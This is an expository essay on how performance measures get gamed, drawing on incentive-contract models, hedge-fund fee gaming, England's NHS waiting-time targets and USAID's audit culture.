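Most measures, unlike a count of hours on one task, respond to a mixture of useful and useless actions. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, describes how the retailer Sears paid car mechanics according to the profits on repairs that customers authorised. The mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs, and Sears abolished the scheme in 1992. At Heinz, division managers received bonuses only if earnings had risen since the previous year. They produced steady earnings growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying for services before receiving them, at some cost to the firm.

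Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that rewards for such measures generally fall short of the ideal even if the worker doesn't mind risk. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, described performance measures by their distortion and risk. Distortion is the degree to which the actions that raise a measure differ from those that serve the goal. Gibbons gives a model that leaves out risk and needs only simple algebra, and credits Baker with a richer version.

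A worker can take two kinds of action, in amounts a₁ and a₂. They affect the value to the employer (V) and the measure (M) in different proportions, and they cost the worker effort:

V = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂

M = m₁a₁ + m₂a₂

cost of effort = ½a₁² + ½a₂²

The employer pays a bonus b for each unit of M. One more unit of the first action earns the worker b × m₁ and costs him a₁, so he keeps going until the two are equal, at a₁ = bm₁. In the same way, a₂ = bm₂. The net gain, which is the value produced minus the cost of the effort, is then:

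net gain = b(v₁m₁ + v₂m₂) − ½b²(m₁² + m₂²)

The first term grows in proportion to the bonus but the second grows with its square, so there is a best bonus, beyond which the extra effort costs more than it is worth. To find it, treat (v₁, v₂) and (m₁, m₂) as arrows on a sheet of paper, with lengths |v| and |m| and an angle θ between them. The arrows point the same way if the actions that raise the measure are, in the same proportions, the actions that create value. Then:

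best bonus = (|v| / |m|) × cos θ

net gain at the best bonus = ½|v|² × cos²θ

With an undistorted measure, θ is zero, so its cosine is 1 and the net gain is ½|v|². The best bonus on a distorted measure therefore yields a fraction cos²θ of that gain.

Suppose both actions are equally valuable but the measure picks up only the first, so the value arrow is (1, 1) and the measure arrow is (1, 0). The angle between them is 45 degrees, and its squared cosine is ½. An undistorted measure would lead the worker to supply one unit of each action, worth 2 at a cost of 1. The best bonus on the distorted measure is 1, which leads him to supply one unit of the first action and none of the second. That is worth 1 at a cost of ½, so the net gain falls from 1 to ½. If the employer doubles the bonus, the worker supplies two units of the first action, which are worth 2 and cost 2, so the net gain is zero. Doubling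 the best bonus has this effect at any angle, and a still larger bonus is worse than no bonus.

Gaming does more harm. Suppose a police force creates value only by preventing burglaries, but officers lower the recorded count three times as much if they put the same effort into discouraging victims from reporting. The value arrow is (1, 0) and the measure arrow is (1, 3), so the squared cosine of the angle between them is one tenth. The best bonus is also one tenth of what it would be for a count that officers couldn't game, and a bonus of one fifth wipes out the benefit. If officers find new ways to discourage reports, the angle widens, and the same bonus that did some good last year may do harm this year.

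An employer can easily underestimate the angle between a measure and his goal, because the two may be closely correlated even when the measure is a poor basis for pay. Gibbons gives the example of a division's accounting earnings and its firm's share price, which are correlated because both rise and fall with the business cycle. But only the share price reflects long-term decisions, so managers whose pay depends on earnings will neglect those decisions. Before choosing a measure, the employer needs to know what people would do to raise it, and past data may not show this if nobody has yet had a reason to try.

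Gibbons's simple model omits competition between actions for the worker's time. Its worker also does nothing without a bonus, whereas Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker gives ten hours for a fixed wage. A bonus in Gibbons's model can therefore leave useful work undone but cannot displace it. If both effects were present, a distorted bonus would presumably do more damage than in either model alone.

Some jobs have hardly any distortion. Gibbons cites a firm that installs car windscreens, where output rose after the firm switched from salaries to paying for each piece of work. Employees worked harder, and the firm attracted people suited to the new scheme. Other employers combine counting with judgement. The manufacturer Lincoln Electric is well known for piece rates, but about half of a worker's pay there was a bonus that depended on a supervisor's opinion of qualities such as cooperation and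 dependability. Courts cannot enforce a bonus based on a supervisor's opinion, so arrangements like this last only if both sides value their reputations enough to keep their word.

### Learning from quick results

People can also drift towards measured goals when nobody pays them to. The organisation theorist James March suggested a reason in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). He distinguished exploitation, refining what an organisation already does, from exploration, looking for something new. Exploitation brings nearer and more certain returns, so organisations that learn from their results get better at it faster than they do at exploration. March argued that this is likely to be effective in the short run but "self-destructive in the long run".

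A newspaper, for instance, can find out within an hour which of two headlines attracts more readers, but may need years to learn whether a bureau in Jakarta was worth its cost. Even if the editor values the headlines and the bureau equally, she will know far more about how well the headlines perform, and when money is short she will find it easier to defend the headline team's budget.

One of March's models concerns what an organisation as a whole can learn. The organisation has a "code", roughly its official view of the world, and its members have their own beliefs about the same facts. Where the two differ, members have some chance in each period of adopting the official view, while the official view shifts towards the members who have been right more often. Fast conformity makes newcomers useful sooner, but if members conform very quickly, they soon all agree with the code. The organisation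 then has nobody left to learn from, and any mistakes still in the code stay there.

March's distinction differs from the one between measured and hard-to-measure goals. For example, a hospital that perfects a proven operation is exploiting what it knows, and its patients benefit. But refinement by trial and error needs quick results, as Christiano also argued, and measured goals provide them. March's account doesn't depend on bonuses, a sponsor or cheating, so the tendency should be widespread. His prediction about the long run, however, agrees with Ngo's expectation that organisations that attend only to short-term figures will suffer later. March's argument doesn't establish how much later this will happen, or whether the people who made the choice will still be there.

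### Selection by a sponsor

The employer in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model loses his own money if he rewards the wrong thing, but a ministry or foundation that distributes other people's money may never find out that it has rewarded the wrong thing. A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not taken from a published model, shows how much an organisation must depend on such a sponsor before it gains from gaming.

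Imagine a large number of charities that start at the same size and compete for the same funds each year. One of them games its measure. It reports scores 10 per cent higher than the others but achieves results 30 per cent worse. A share s of the money follows scores, because the donors see only reports, and the rest follows results, perhaps because it comes from people who use the charities' services. Compared with an honest rival, the gamer grows each year by a factor of:

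1.1 × s + 0.7 × (1 − s)

This exceeds 1, and the gamer outgrows its rivals, only if more than 75 per cent of resources follow the score (s > 0.75). If half the resources follow results, the gamer shrinks by 10 per cent a year relative to its rivals.

More generally, the threshold is the gamer's deficit in results divided by the sum of that deficit and its edge in score. A gamer with a 30 per cent edge and a 10 per cent deficit gains on its rivals once more than a quarter of the money follows scores. Gaming that raises scores a lot and does moderate harm can therefore spread even among organisations that depend heavily on satisfied customers. It spreads faster the further the share of money that follows scores is above the threshold. When 80 per cent of the money follows scores, the gamer in the first example gains 2 per cent a year on its rivals and takes 35 years to become twice their size.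 When all of the money does, it takes just over seven years.

This sketch assumes that the edge and the deficit stay constant, that money follows results without delay, and that nobody imitates the gamer. If every charity learned to game equally well, none would have an edge in score or outgrow the others, but all of them would achieve 30 per cent less. An observer who looked only for gamers displacing honest charities would miss this loss.

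*Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2019) combines imitation, effort and selection in a computer simulation. Each competitor has a talent, a level of effort and a set of practices, which may lean towards the proxy or towards the goal society cares about. In every round, the competitors look at one another's scores and decide how hard to work. Some of those with the lowest scores then drop out, and new competitors replace them, inheriting the winners' practices with small random changes. Braganza drew on earlier work about selection among scientific laboratories.

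He describes the quality of a proxy by its angle to the goal, as in Baker's model, and calls the cosine of that angle the information the proxy contains. At 60 degrees the cosine is one half, so even competitors who pursue only the proxy do some good. At 90 degrees their work has no effect on the goal, and at 120 degrees it does harm. Competition is the share of competitors who count as losers, so at 0.9 only the top tenth are safe.

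In Braganza's model, corruption tends to rise and then settle at a level that depends on how informative the proxy is and how strongly people want to do their jobs well for its own sake. This result is milder than the paper's title, which describes corruption as inevitable. Stronger competition mostly affects how quickly corruption reaches that level. People work hardest when competition is moderate, because those who are safe or have no hope of winning gain little from extra effort. If this is right, a ministry with a bad measure would do better to find a more informative one, or to avoid demoralising its staff, than to reduce the number of losers.

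But Braganza's simulation cannot settle whether competitors who game the proxy are punished for it in practice, because he leaves such punishment out. Competitors survive according to their scores alone, as if s were 100 per cent in the charity example, and only their own consciences lead them to pursue the goal. He defends this by defining the proxy as whatever determines who survives, so if dissatisfied customers can close a firm, their satisfaction is part of the proxy. This definition is consistent, but it guarantees that proxies win, much as Christiano's claim did once he counted long-term survival as a measured goal. The simulation is most informative about systems such as grant competitions, in which a committee's ranking almost entirely determines who survives.

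### Selection by rare failure

Poor results usually do an organisation little harm for a long time, and then a bank collapses or a regulator finds the falsified records. A second illustration, also invented, therefore treats failure as a rare event. An organisation that games its measure grows faster than an honest rival by g a year, but it suffers failures at an average rate of h a year and loses a fraction L of its size in each one. Honest organisations do not fail in this way.

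The typical gamer falls behind its honest rival if:

g < −h × ln(1 − L)

Gamers as a group, if they fail independently of one another, fall behind only if:

g < h × L

Suppose that g is 5 per cent, h is 4 per cent and L is 80 per cent. A failure leaves a gamer at a fifth of its former size, and if it grows 5 per cent a year faster than its rival, it needs about 32 years to recover the lost ground. Failures arrive every 25 years on average, so the typical gamer falls behind. It would need to grow 6.4 per cent a year faster than its rival to keep up. In an average year, however, only one gamer in 25 fails, which reduces the group's total resources by 3.2 per cent, so gamers as a group still gain 1.8 per cent on their rivals.

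Both statements can be true because a few lucky gamers grow enormous. After fifty years the gamers would have fared as follows.

| Number of failures | Share of gamers | Size compared with an honest rival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 12.2 times |
| One | 27% | 2.4 times |
| Two | 27% | 0.5 times |
| Three or more | 32% | Less than 0.1 times |

Most gamers have ended up smaller than the honest organisations, but on average they are about two and a half times as large, and the lucky 14 per cent hold roughly two-thirds of everything the group owns. Someone who asked which methods the largest organisations used would conclude that gaming works.

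Ngo's reply to Christiano and Lindbergh's reply to Wentworth both concern what happens to an organisation that neglects its purpose, and they are right about the typical gamer here. But Christiano was asking who comes to control a growing share of resources, and the growth of gamers as a group matters more to that question. The group does better than its typical member because gamers fail independently. If a single event, such as a fall in house prices, hits all gamers together, the whole group loses four-fifths of its resources at once and does no better over time than its typical member.

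Failures this rare also give the people in charge little warning. Over any five years, 82 per cent of gamers pass unharmed, so a chief executive with a five-year term will probably leave with a good record. Wells Fargo, the American bank, is a real example of delayed failure. If failures came twice as often and each caused half the loss, a third of gamers would suffer one within five years, up from 18 per cent. But the typical gamer would then outgrow its rivals, because a loss of 40 per cent is much easier to recover from than one of 80 per cent. A regulator who wants to discipline individual managers may therefore prefer different penalties from one who wants to limit the growth of gaming organisations.

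The sketch assumes that gamers grow faster until they fail. Foster and Young (2007) showed in *The Hedge Fund Game* how a fund manager with no skill can deliberately produce this pattern. Hedge funds often disclose little about how they invest, so their investors see mainly the returns. A manager who wants to appear to beat the market by 10 per cent a year can sell options that in effect insure the buyers against an unlikely market event, and report the premiums as profit. If the event happens, the fund loses everything.

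A fair bet that turns $100 into $110 when it succeeds must lose the whole $100 one time in eleven. Foster and Young proved that a manager can arrange such a bet every year, whatever returns he wants to imitate and without knowing how a skilled manager earns them. His chance of showing a 10 per cent excess return ten years in a row is at least 1 in 1.1¹⁰, or about 38.6 per cent. A common contract pays managers 2 per cent of the fund each year and 20 per cent of the excess return. With a fund of $100 million that would otherwise earn 5 per cent, the imitator can expect to make more than $40 million over the ten years. A skilled manager would make over $80 million.

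The usual remedies don't work well. Some contracts pay a bonus only if the fund exceeds its previous peak, but the imitator's fund rises every year until it collapses, so it always meets the condition. Investors could withhold the bonus for ten years. The imitator then has only a 38.6 per cent chance of receiving it, but if he does, the fund will have grown to $352 million and the bonus will be $43.3 million. Foster and Young call $43.3 million the expected value, but multiplying it by the chance of receiving it gives only about $16.7 million. This is still a large reward for a manager with no skill, and he also collects the yearly management fee until the fund collapses. Investors could also demand a deposit that the manager forfeits if returns are poor. But a skilled manager could have invested that money at his own high rate of return, so the deposit is expensive for him too. Foster and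 Young showed that any penalty large enough to keep out unskilled managers who don't mind risk would also keep out skilled ones.

Before fees, the imitator's expected return to investors is no higher than the market's. In the terms of the earlier sketch, the extra growth and the losses of such managers cancel out, so as a group they would grow at the same rate as managers who simply followed the market. They can still grow by attracting new money, because investors favour managers with good records. A manager with a copied record attracts as much new money as the manager he is copying, until his fund collapses.

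A cautious person might hesitate to run a business that will probably fail within ten years. Foster and Young point out that he could instead start a family of funds, apparently under separate managers, each making independent bets. Several would collapse, but his total earnings would almost certainly be close to the average. He would then own the whole group in the sketch. An investor who holds shares in many companies that all take hidden risks may be in a similar position, since he loses little when one of them fails.

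Foster and Young assume that investors judge by returns alone and that options are available at fair prices. They show what an unskilled manager could do, but don't establish how many managers do it. They mention research finding that the returns of many share-trading funds resemble those from selling insurance against a market fall, but caution that this doesn't prove intent. A manager who sincerely believes he has found a safe source of profit will expose investors to the same risks and attract the same money as a fraudster, so selection can favour hidden risk even when managers are honest.

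Other economists have designed contracts that reduce the temptation to take hidden risks. *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, a paper in the Journal of Finance, proposes long-term contracts that shift payment dates to deter managers from hiding rare, large losses. Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2018), in *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent*, study a worker who can freely add risk to his output. If he doesn't mind risk and the employer cannot make him pay for losses, the employer's most profitable contract gives him a constant share of what he produces. He then gains nothing on average by gambling, but the contract does not help an investor tell skill from luck.

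Foster and Young argue in their published paper, *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (2010), that unskilled managers can capture a sizeable part of the fees intended for skilled ones, even if investors postpone payment, reclaim bonuses or impose penalties. They favour having managers disclose what they hold and how they invest, so that investors can judge the method as well as the result. Waiting for funds to collapse is a poor substitute. *Hedge Funds the Sting Is in the Tail*, in Project Syndicate, points out that investors in a collapsed fund cannot tell whether bad management or bad luck was to blame, and may well choose their next manager by his track record again.

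## English hospitals: waiting-time targets set by a ministry

In the charity example, a charity that gamed its scores outgrew honest rivals only if most of the money followed scores. English hospitals after 2000 were close to that extreme. Taxes pay for the National Health Service (NHS), most patients went to their local hospital, and the ministry judged managers by the waiting times their hospitals reported. Measured goals outcompeted harder-to-measure ones there, as expected if they do so wherever a sponsor reads the numbers. Some hospitals gamed the targets, but patients also waited less, and some patients probably survived because of the shorter waits.

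### Stars, sackings and maximum waits

In the early 1990s some patients waited more than two years for hospital treatment, and Labour made shorter waits one of its pledges at the 1997 election. In 2000 the government announced limits that would tighten each year. By the end of March 2001 nobody was to wait more than 18 months for non-emergency admission to hospital. The limit fell to 15 months, then 12, then 9, and reached 6 in December 2005. In emergency departments, staff had to admit, discharge or transfer patients within four hours.

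From 2001 the ministry also published a rating of zero to three stars for each NHS trust, an organisation that runs one or more hospitals or another service such as ambulances. Bevan and Hood (2006) explain in *What's Measured Is What Matters* that the rating combined about 50 kinds of target into one score, with special weight on a few, including waiting times. Managers of badly rated trusts could lose their jobs, while those of highly rated trusts got more freedom from central control and could keep certain surpluses. People called the regime "targets and terror", and Bevan and Hood compare it with Soviet production targets.

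Ambulance response times suggest that the threats mattered. Since 1996 ambulances had been supposed to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some ambulance trusts managed only 40 per cent. The target then began to count heavily towards the stars, which affected managers' careers, and by the end of 2002–03 the worst trust was reporting nearly 70 per cent.

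### England compared with Scotland

British governments usually introduce health policies everywhere at once, so nobody can observe what would have happened without them. The English targets were an exception, because Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland took charge of their own health services in 1999 and none adopted the English regime. Scotland kept a guaranteed maximum wait of 12 months, later nine, but published no waiting times for individual hospitals and did not threaten managers.

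Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, used this split to estimate the effect of the regime:

effect = (England after − England before) − (Scotland after − Scotland before)

The subtraction removes anything that changed equally in both countries. It is valid only if English and Scottish waits would otherwise have moved together, and before 1999 their trends were statistically indistinguishable. The share of patients on the waiting list who had waited more than six months fell by 6 to 9 percentage points more in England than in Scotland, depending on the data. That was about a fifth of England's starting share. For waits of more than a year, the equivalent reduction was about three-fifths. When the economists allowed for staff numbers, the six-month estimate shrank from about 6 percentage points to under 4, so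 extra staff may explain part of the improvement.

Scotland's published figures understated long waits because officials left out patients who had postponed treatment, patients whose cases they considered a low priority, and several other groups. In December 2002 these patients made up 28 per cent of everyone waiting. The published figures showed almost no one waiting more than a year, but when the missing patients were included, about a tenth of the list had waited that long. Propper and colleagues suggest that officials may have left these patients out partly to hide long waits, which would mean that a government can manipulate waiting lists without threatening anyone.

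A follow-up paper, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), measured how long patients had waited by the time they were admitted. Compared with Scotland, the regime shortened the average wait by 13 days and the 90th percentile, the wait that only the slowest tenth of patients exceed, by 55 days. The estimates imply that the 90th percentile fell by about 21 days in England and rose by about 34 in Scotland, so most of the effect was an increase that England avoided. Waits in Wales and Northern Ireland followed a similar path to Scotland's, which makes it more plausible that England's would have lengthened too. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compared England with Wales, where the main difference was what happened to hospitals that failed. Propper and colleagues report that this comparison also showed shorter waits under the English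 regime.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies that hospitals would neglect whatever the ministry didn't count. Propper and colleagues checked whether hospitals had admitted fewer people, and found that non-emergency admissions rose by 11 per cent relative to Scotland. They found no sign that hospitals turned away emergencies or sent patients home early, nor any sign that urgent cases had to give way to patients who were about to exceed the limit, although the shortest waits lengthened by about a day. Death rates after admission did not worsen, and on some measures they improved.

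They did find that hospitals under more pressure from the targets took some patients off their waiting lists, temporarily or for good. They concluded from the death rates that this had not harmed patients' health. Those rates are reassuring about the worst outcome, but they don't measure other harms, such as months of pain or loss of sight.

### What hospitals did to the figures

The evidence Bevan and Hood collected from inspectors, auditors and doctors is much less favourable than the averages. Inspectors found that staff in a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. A graph of accurately recorded response times declines unevenly after its peak, but the graphs for some trusts had a spike at eight minutes and a gap just after it. Trusts also decided for themselves which calls were life-threatening, and the proportion of calls they classified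 this way ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent.

Some emergency departments kept patients outside in ambulances until they were confident of dealing with them within four hours, because the wait was timed only from when patients entered the department. Those ambulances could not answer other calls. Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period when the ministry was measuring waits. Another target required hospitals to find a bed within 12 hours for each emergency patient they admitted, and some met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. Bevan and Hood treat all of these as gaming, but the extra staff presumably did shorten waits, though only during the measurement period.

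Waiting lists for surgery were also open to manipulation. The National Audit Office found that nine trusts had adjusted their lists improperly, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some of the staff responsible were juniors following a mistaken procedure, but others seem to have falsified the lists deliberately. Auditors later made spot checks at 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three.

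In the worst case, a large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and this is probably an underestimate. Every new patient the hospital counted had seen a doctor, so an auditor checking the figures would have found nothing wrong.

Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the reported improvement was genuine. In the studies they cite, between 7 and 33 per cent of trusts had gamed a target. These percentages don't show how much of the improvement was false, because a trust that falsified a few records might also have treated thousands of patients sooner.

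Patient surveys provide a rough check on the official figures. Officially, the share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in the spring of 2004. In the surveys, the share who did not report getting through within four hours fell from 31 per cent in 2002–03 to 23 per cent in 2004–05. Patients may misremember, and the periods don't match exactly. Taken at face value, the surveys show an improvement of about a quarter, while the official figures show one of about three-quarters. This resembles the New York crime figures, which exaggerated a real improvement.

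### Measuring the effect of the four-hour limit

In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) studied how the four-hour limit affected patients, using records of 24.7 million visits to 184 English emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. The star ratings had ended by then, but hospitals still had to meet the limit for 95 per cent of patients. A hospital that missed this target in a given week was fined about $300 for each patient over the limit, roughly twice what it received for treating an average patient. Managers who kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs.

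A graph of how long patients stayed has a large spike just before four hours. Data from a large American hospital contain no such spike. Gruber and colleagues used the spike to estimate what would have happened without the limit, using a technique that economists developed to study how people adjust their incomes to tax thresholds. They assumed that the limit didn't affect patients who left within three hours or stayed more than six hours and forty minutes, then fitted a smooth curve to the data for those patients and extended it across the gap. The difference between the curve and the real figures shows how many patients left earlier because of the limit. On average, patients in the affected range left 21 minutes sooner, and those whom the limit moved from after the four-hour mark to before it left 59 minutes sooner.

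Deaths are harder to compare, because the patients whom staff hurried through tended to be sicker than those who would have left by then anyway. Their arrival raises the death rate among patients leaving just before four hours even if the limit harms nobody. Gruber and colleagues therefore separated two effects:

observed death rate = rate without the limit + effect of the changed mix of patients + effect of the limit on patients' health

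In an invented example, 80 per cent of the patients who leave in the last hour before the limit would have left then anyway, and 2 per cent of them die within a month. The other 20 per cent would have stayed longer without the limit, and 4 per cent of them would have died within a month. If the limit had no effect on health, the combined death rate would be 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4 per cent. If only 2.1 per cent died, the limit would have reduced the death rate by 0.3 percentage points, or an eighth.

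The real reduction in 30-day mortality was 0.4 percentage points, or 14 per cent of the expected deaths. After a year the difference had shrunk to about 3 per cent. Doctors ordered more tests and were 12 per cent more likely to admit a patient. The extra admissions involved hardly any additional treatment, so many were probably just a way to end the recorded wait. They still cost the government money, and the total cost of care over 30 days rose by about 5 per cent. Gruber and colleagues put the cost of each year of life saved at $43,000 if the benefit lasts only a year. That is slightly above the range that British health officials usually accept and well below common American valuations.

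The result depends on the assumption that the patients whom staff hurried through were typical of those who would otherwise have stayed past four hours. The two groups were similar in age, but the hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories. If they were also sicker in ways the records don't show, the true reduction in deaths would be larger than the estimate. False records could also have produced the spike, but an analysis of the final digits of recorded times suggested that staff had miscoded fewer than 1 per cent of them.

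The study has two more important limits. First, it estimates what would happen if the target were removed but hospitals kept the staff and computer systems they had acquired to meet it, so it doesn't compare hospitals before and after the policy. Second, the data measure waiting time only from when a patient enters the department, so the estimate excludes any harm to people waiting outside in ambulances, or at home for an ambulance stuck in the queue.

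### Why a target that hospitals gamed could save lives

The limit shortened waits in emergency departments and increased hospital admissions, and either change could have saved lives. Gruber and colleagues compared groups of patients to separate the two effects. Across 36 groups of diagnoses, waits and deaths both fell most for the most dangerous conditions, but admissions rose no more for these than for others. When wards were crowded, the limit led to fewer extra admissions but shortened waits by about as much, and the fall in deaths was no smaller. Most of the reduction in deaths was also among people with conditions known to benefit from rapid treatment. In a column on VoxEU, the economists caution that these comparisons don't prove cause and effect, but they point strongly to shorter waits as the reason deaths fell.

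So the measure was close to the goal for the patients who mattered most. Delay itself harms someone with a serious infection, whereas the recorded value of a stolen bicycle doesn't affect its owner. In the earlier models' terms, the distortion was small. Departments also had easier ways to meet the limit than faking compliance. Computer screens changed colour when a patient had waited three hours, and most departments employed someone to watch the clock and tell doctors that a decision was due. A doctor who then ordered a scan or sent the patient to a ward may have done so only to satisfy the manager, but the patient still got a diagnosis or saw a specialist sooner.

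Doctors presumably wanted their patients to live, yet they needed a crude rule to make them do this. Gruber and colleagues suggest that doctors may not know exactly how much delay harms their patients. If an extra hour of waiting kills one patient in several hundred, no doctor could notice it from her own cases. The death would probably happen days later on a ward and look like the result of the illness. In this case a simple count helped the harder-to-measure goal, because it drew attention to something that experienced people could not see.

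Later evidence supports the same conclusion. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* reports a study of more than five million patients in England between 2016 and 2018, which found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed to between six and eight hours after arrival. *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality* (Black, 2022) used similar evidence to argue for keeping the four-hour target when NHS England, the body that runs the service, planned to abolish it. Critics of the target were right that the exact figure of four hours is arbitrary, but they seem to have been wrong that the target was unrelated to patients' health.

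### Mid Staffordshire

Between about 2005 and 2009, patients at Stafford Hospital suffered neglect of a kind that waiting-time figures do not measure. Staff left some of them without food, water or clean sheets, and receptionists without clinical training judged how urgently emergency patients needed care. The Mid Staffordshire trust, which ran the hospital, had been cutting staff to balance its books while it applied to become a foundation trust, a status that brings more independence. The public inquiry led by the barrister Robert Francis, which reported in 2013, blamed the failure partly on the trust's focus on national access targets, its finances and its application, at the expense of acceptable care.

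Francis's finding doesn't isolate the effect of the targets, because a hospital short of nurses would have neglected patients even without targets. The finding is also compatible with the statistical studies, since an average across 184 emergency departments can improve while one hospital becomes dreadful, and a patient whom nobody washes or feeds may well survive for 30 days. Both kinds of evidence fit the view that the targets improved the things they measured but gave managers little reason to protect other aspects of care.

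Before the scandal broke, Bevan and Hood had warned that a three-star trust could contain a scandalously poor clinical service, and cited research that found no relation between a hospital's stars and the quality of its intensive care. They recommended visits by inspectors, partly because staff distressed by what they see will often tip off a visitor. But regulators were then moving towards self-assessment and the analysis of existing data. At Stafford, it took a campaign by patients' relatives and a high death rate to bring investigators in, several years after the neglect began.

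### League tables and the disputed waiting list

The last star ratings appeared in July 2005, but England has since returned to the idea. In September 2025 the government began publishing quarterly league tables that rank NHS trusts on a combination of measures, including waiting, safety and finances. Ministers promised the top trusts more freedom and said that managers of persistently poor ones could lose pay. The tables cover more than the old key targets did, but a single rank can hide a bad ward in a good hospital, as the stars did.

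The waiting list has also become contentious. In 2025 NHS England was paying hospitals to check their lists and remove people who no longer needed to be on them. It described this as routine maintenance, since some patients have died, been treated elsewhere, changed their minds or been listed twice. Researchers at the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, pointed out that very many patients were leaving the list without a hospital reporting that it had treated them, which makes it hard to tell how much of a fall in the list is due to treatment.

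Both sides have a point, because hospitals can remove patients from the list honestly or dishonestly. The list gets one name shorter whether a surgeon replaces a man's hip or a clerk deletes him because he didn't answer a letter. Removals were common under the earlier regime too, when about 15 per cent of the people who left the English list each quarter had not been admitted. Following a random sample of removed patients for a year and counting how many still needed treatment could settle much of the argument. Paying hospitals for each removal gives them a reason not to check too carefully whether the patient still needs treatment.

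### Where hospitals improved and where they gamed

The threat to managers' jobs produced both the improvement and much of the gaming, so it can't explain the balance between them. Propper and colleagues could not separate the effects of the targets, the penalties and the publication of each hospital's results, because all three began at the same time. Differences between the targets are more informative.

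Hospitals improved most where they could meet the target honestly and had the money to do so. Health spending was rising, and hospitals could shorten waits by treating more people and making decisions sooner in emergency departments. If the ministry had set the same targets while cutting budgets, managers would have had to take time from other work, as they did at the eye clinic.

Falsification was easiest where the people under pressure also kept the record and nobody else could easily contradict it. An ambulance controller can record a nine-minute response as eight, and the caller is unlikely to have timed it. A patient who has sat in a corridor all night knows roughly how long he was there and can report it in a survey. But a survey about waiting would not have saved the eye patients, because their hospital reported its figures correctly. Only a count of delayed follow-ups, or a visit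 from someone who asked about them, would have exposed the harm in time.

Bevan and Hood wanted independent audits of the figures and some uncertainty about when and how inspectors would check them. The ministry did little of either. It received much of its data from the trusts it was judging, and evidence of gaming emerged mostly by accident. Bevan and Hood suspected that the government preferred not to look for gaming. Ministers had promised voters shorter waits, and a thorough audit could only have made their own results look worse.

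## Aid agencies: projects managed by numbers and by judgement

People who depend on foreign aid cannot vote out the government that pays for it, whereas patients in England could report their waits in a survey and vote against the government responsible. If an American-funded irrigation scheme in Malawi fails, the farmers will know, but the taxpayers who paid for it and the members of Congress who approved the money will probably never see it. Congress relies on the aid agency's reports, and the agency's headquarters relies on reports from its field staff. In the terms of the earlier charity example, nearly all the money can depend on scores.

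The United States and Britain nevertheless ran their aid agencies very differently. The United States Agency for International Development (USAID) answered to the Secretary of State and had to fight for its budget every year. By one 2006 estimate, lawmakers had set the purpose of almost three-quarters of its money in advance. Britain's Department for International Development (DFID) was a separate ministry with its own cabinet minister, a stable budget and strong support in Parliament.

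### Natsios's claim

Andrew Natsios, who ran USAID for most of George W. Bush's presidency, claimed in *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development* (2010) that the easier an aid programme is to measure, the less it does to transform a country. He divided USAID's work into delivering goods and services, building local institutions, and persuading governments to change their policies. A charity can vaccinate children and count them within weeks, but teaching a health ministry to run its own vaccinations takes years and may fail because the ministry doesn't cooperate.

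Natsios thought that money had moved towards programmes whose results could be counted. Health programmes' share of the American aid budget rose from about 6 per cent in 1995 to nearly 30 per cent in 2008. Excluding Iraq and Afghanistan, only 4 per cent went to the rule of law and good government in 2009. USAID staff considered scholarships for officials and others from poor countries the agency's most successful programme, but it cut them from 17,000 or 18,000 in the 1980s to fewer than 1,000 a year.

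The budget figures are weak evidence that measurement caused the shift. Natsios himself points out that nobody lobbies in favour of disease, whereas American farmers may object to aid to foreign farmers, and powerful people in poor countries often resist legal reform. The AIDS epidemic also gave governments a good reason to spend more on health.

His claim is also partly true by definition, because he uses "transformational" mainly for work on institutions and policy. Some of his own examples suggest that the results of such work can be measured but are slow to appear. A study of 20 years of USAID's democracy programmes found that they had made countries more democratic on two standard indices, often after a delay of several years. In Afghanistan, USAID helped build a national network of clinics, and its staff warned Natsios in 2001 that results would take at least six or seven years. By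 2008 the death rate among children under five had fallen by 26 per cent. A legislature that wanted figures every year would have seen little improvement for most of that time.

Natsios is not neutral. Before he joined USAID he ran the overseas programmes of World Vision, a Christian charity, and charities that receive aid have an interest in fewer audits. World Vision received $344 million in American aid money and food in 2009, according to The New Republic's *Losing Hearts and Minds*. But people with less to gain have agreed with him. The Foreign Service Journal's *A Clash of Bureaucracies* (2021) recommends his essay and describes his central claim as something officers quickly learn in the field.

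### How auditors change the work

Natsios calls the officials who check on other officials the "counter-bureaucracy". They include inspectors general, the White House budget office and Congress's auditors. They can punish an aid officer who files the wrong paperwork, but nobody punishes one who never talks to local politicians or business people, though Natsios regards such conversations as the core of the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that officers in this position will shift their effort towards the paperwork. Ken Schofield, a former head of USAID's office in the Philippines, estimated that reporting and budgeting dominated almost eight months of every year.

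Herbert Beckington, a retired Marine general, was USAID's inspector general from 1977 to 1994. He told the Washington Post that white-collar crime was more common at the agency than in downtown Detroit. In his audits, he criticised projects for missed deadlines and incomplete paperwork. Natsios argues that delay is often a sign that a project is going well, because villagers and ministries take time to agree on what they want. Natsios also noticed that Beckington left disaster relief alone, and later attributed this to its popularity and its quick, visible results.

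The auditors also had a measured goal, since they justified their budgets partly by the dollars they had saved. USAID staff told Natsios that this encouraged the auditors to exaggerate waste. Natsios accepts that somebody has to trace the money and investigate theft, but he objects to auditors judging whether a programme works, because they tend to judge it by whatever is on paper.

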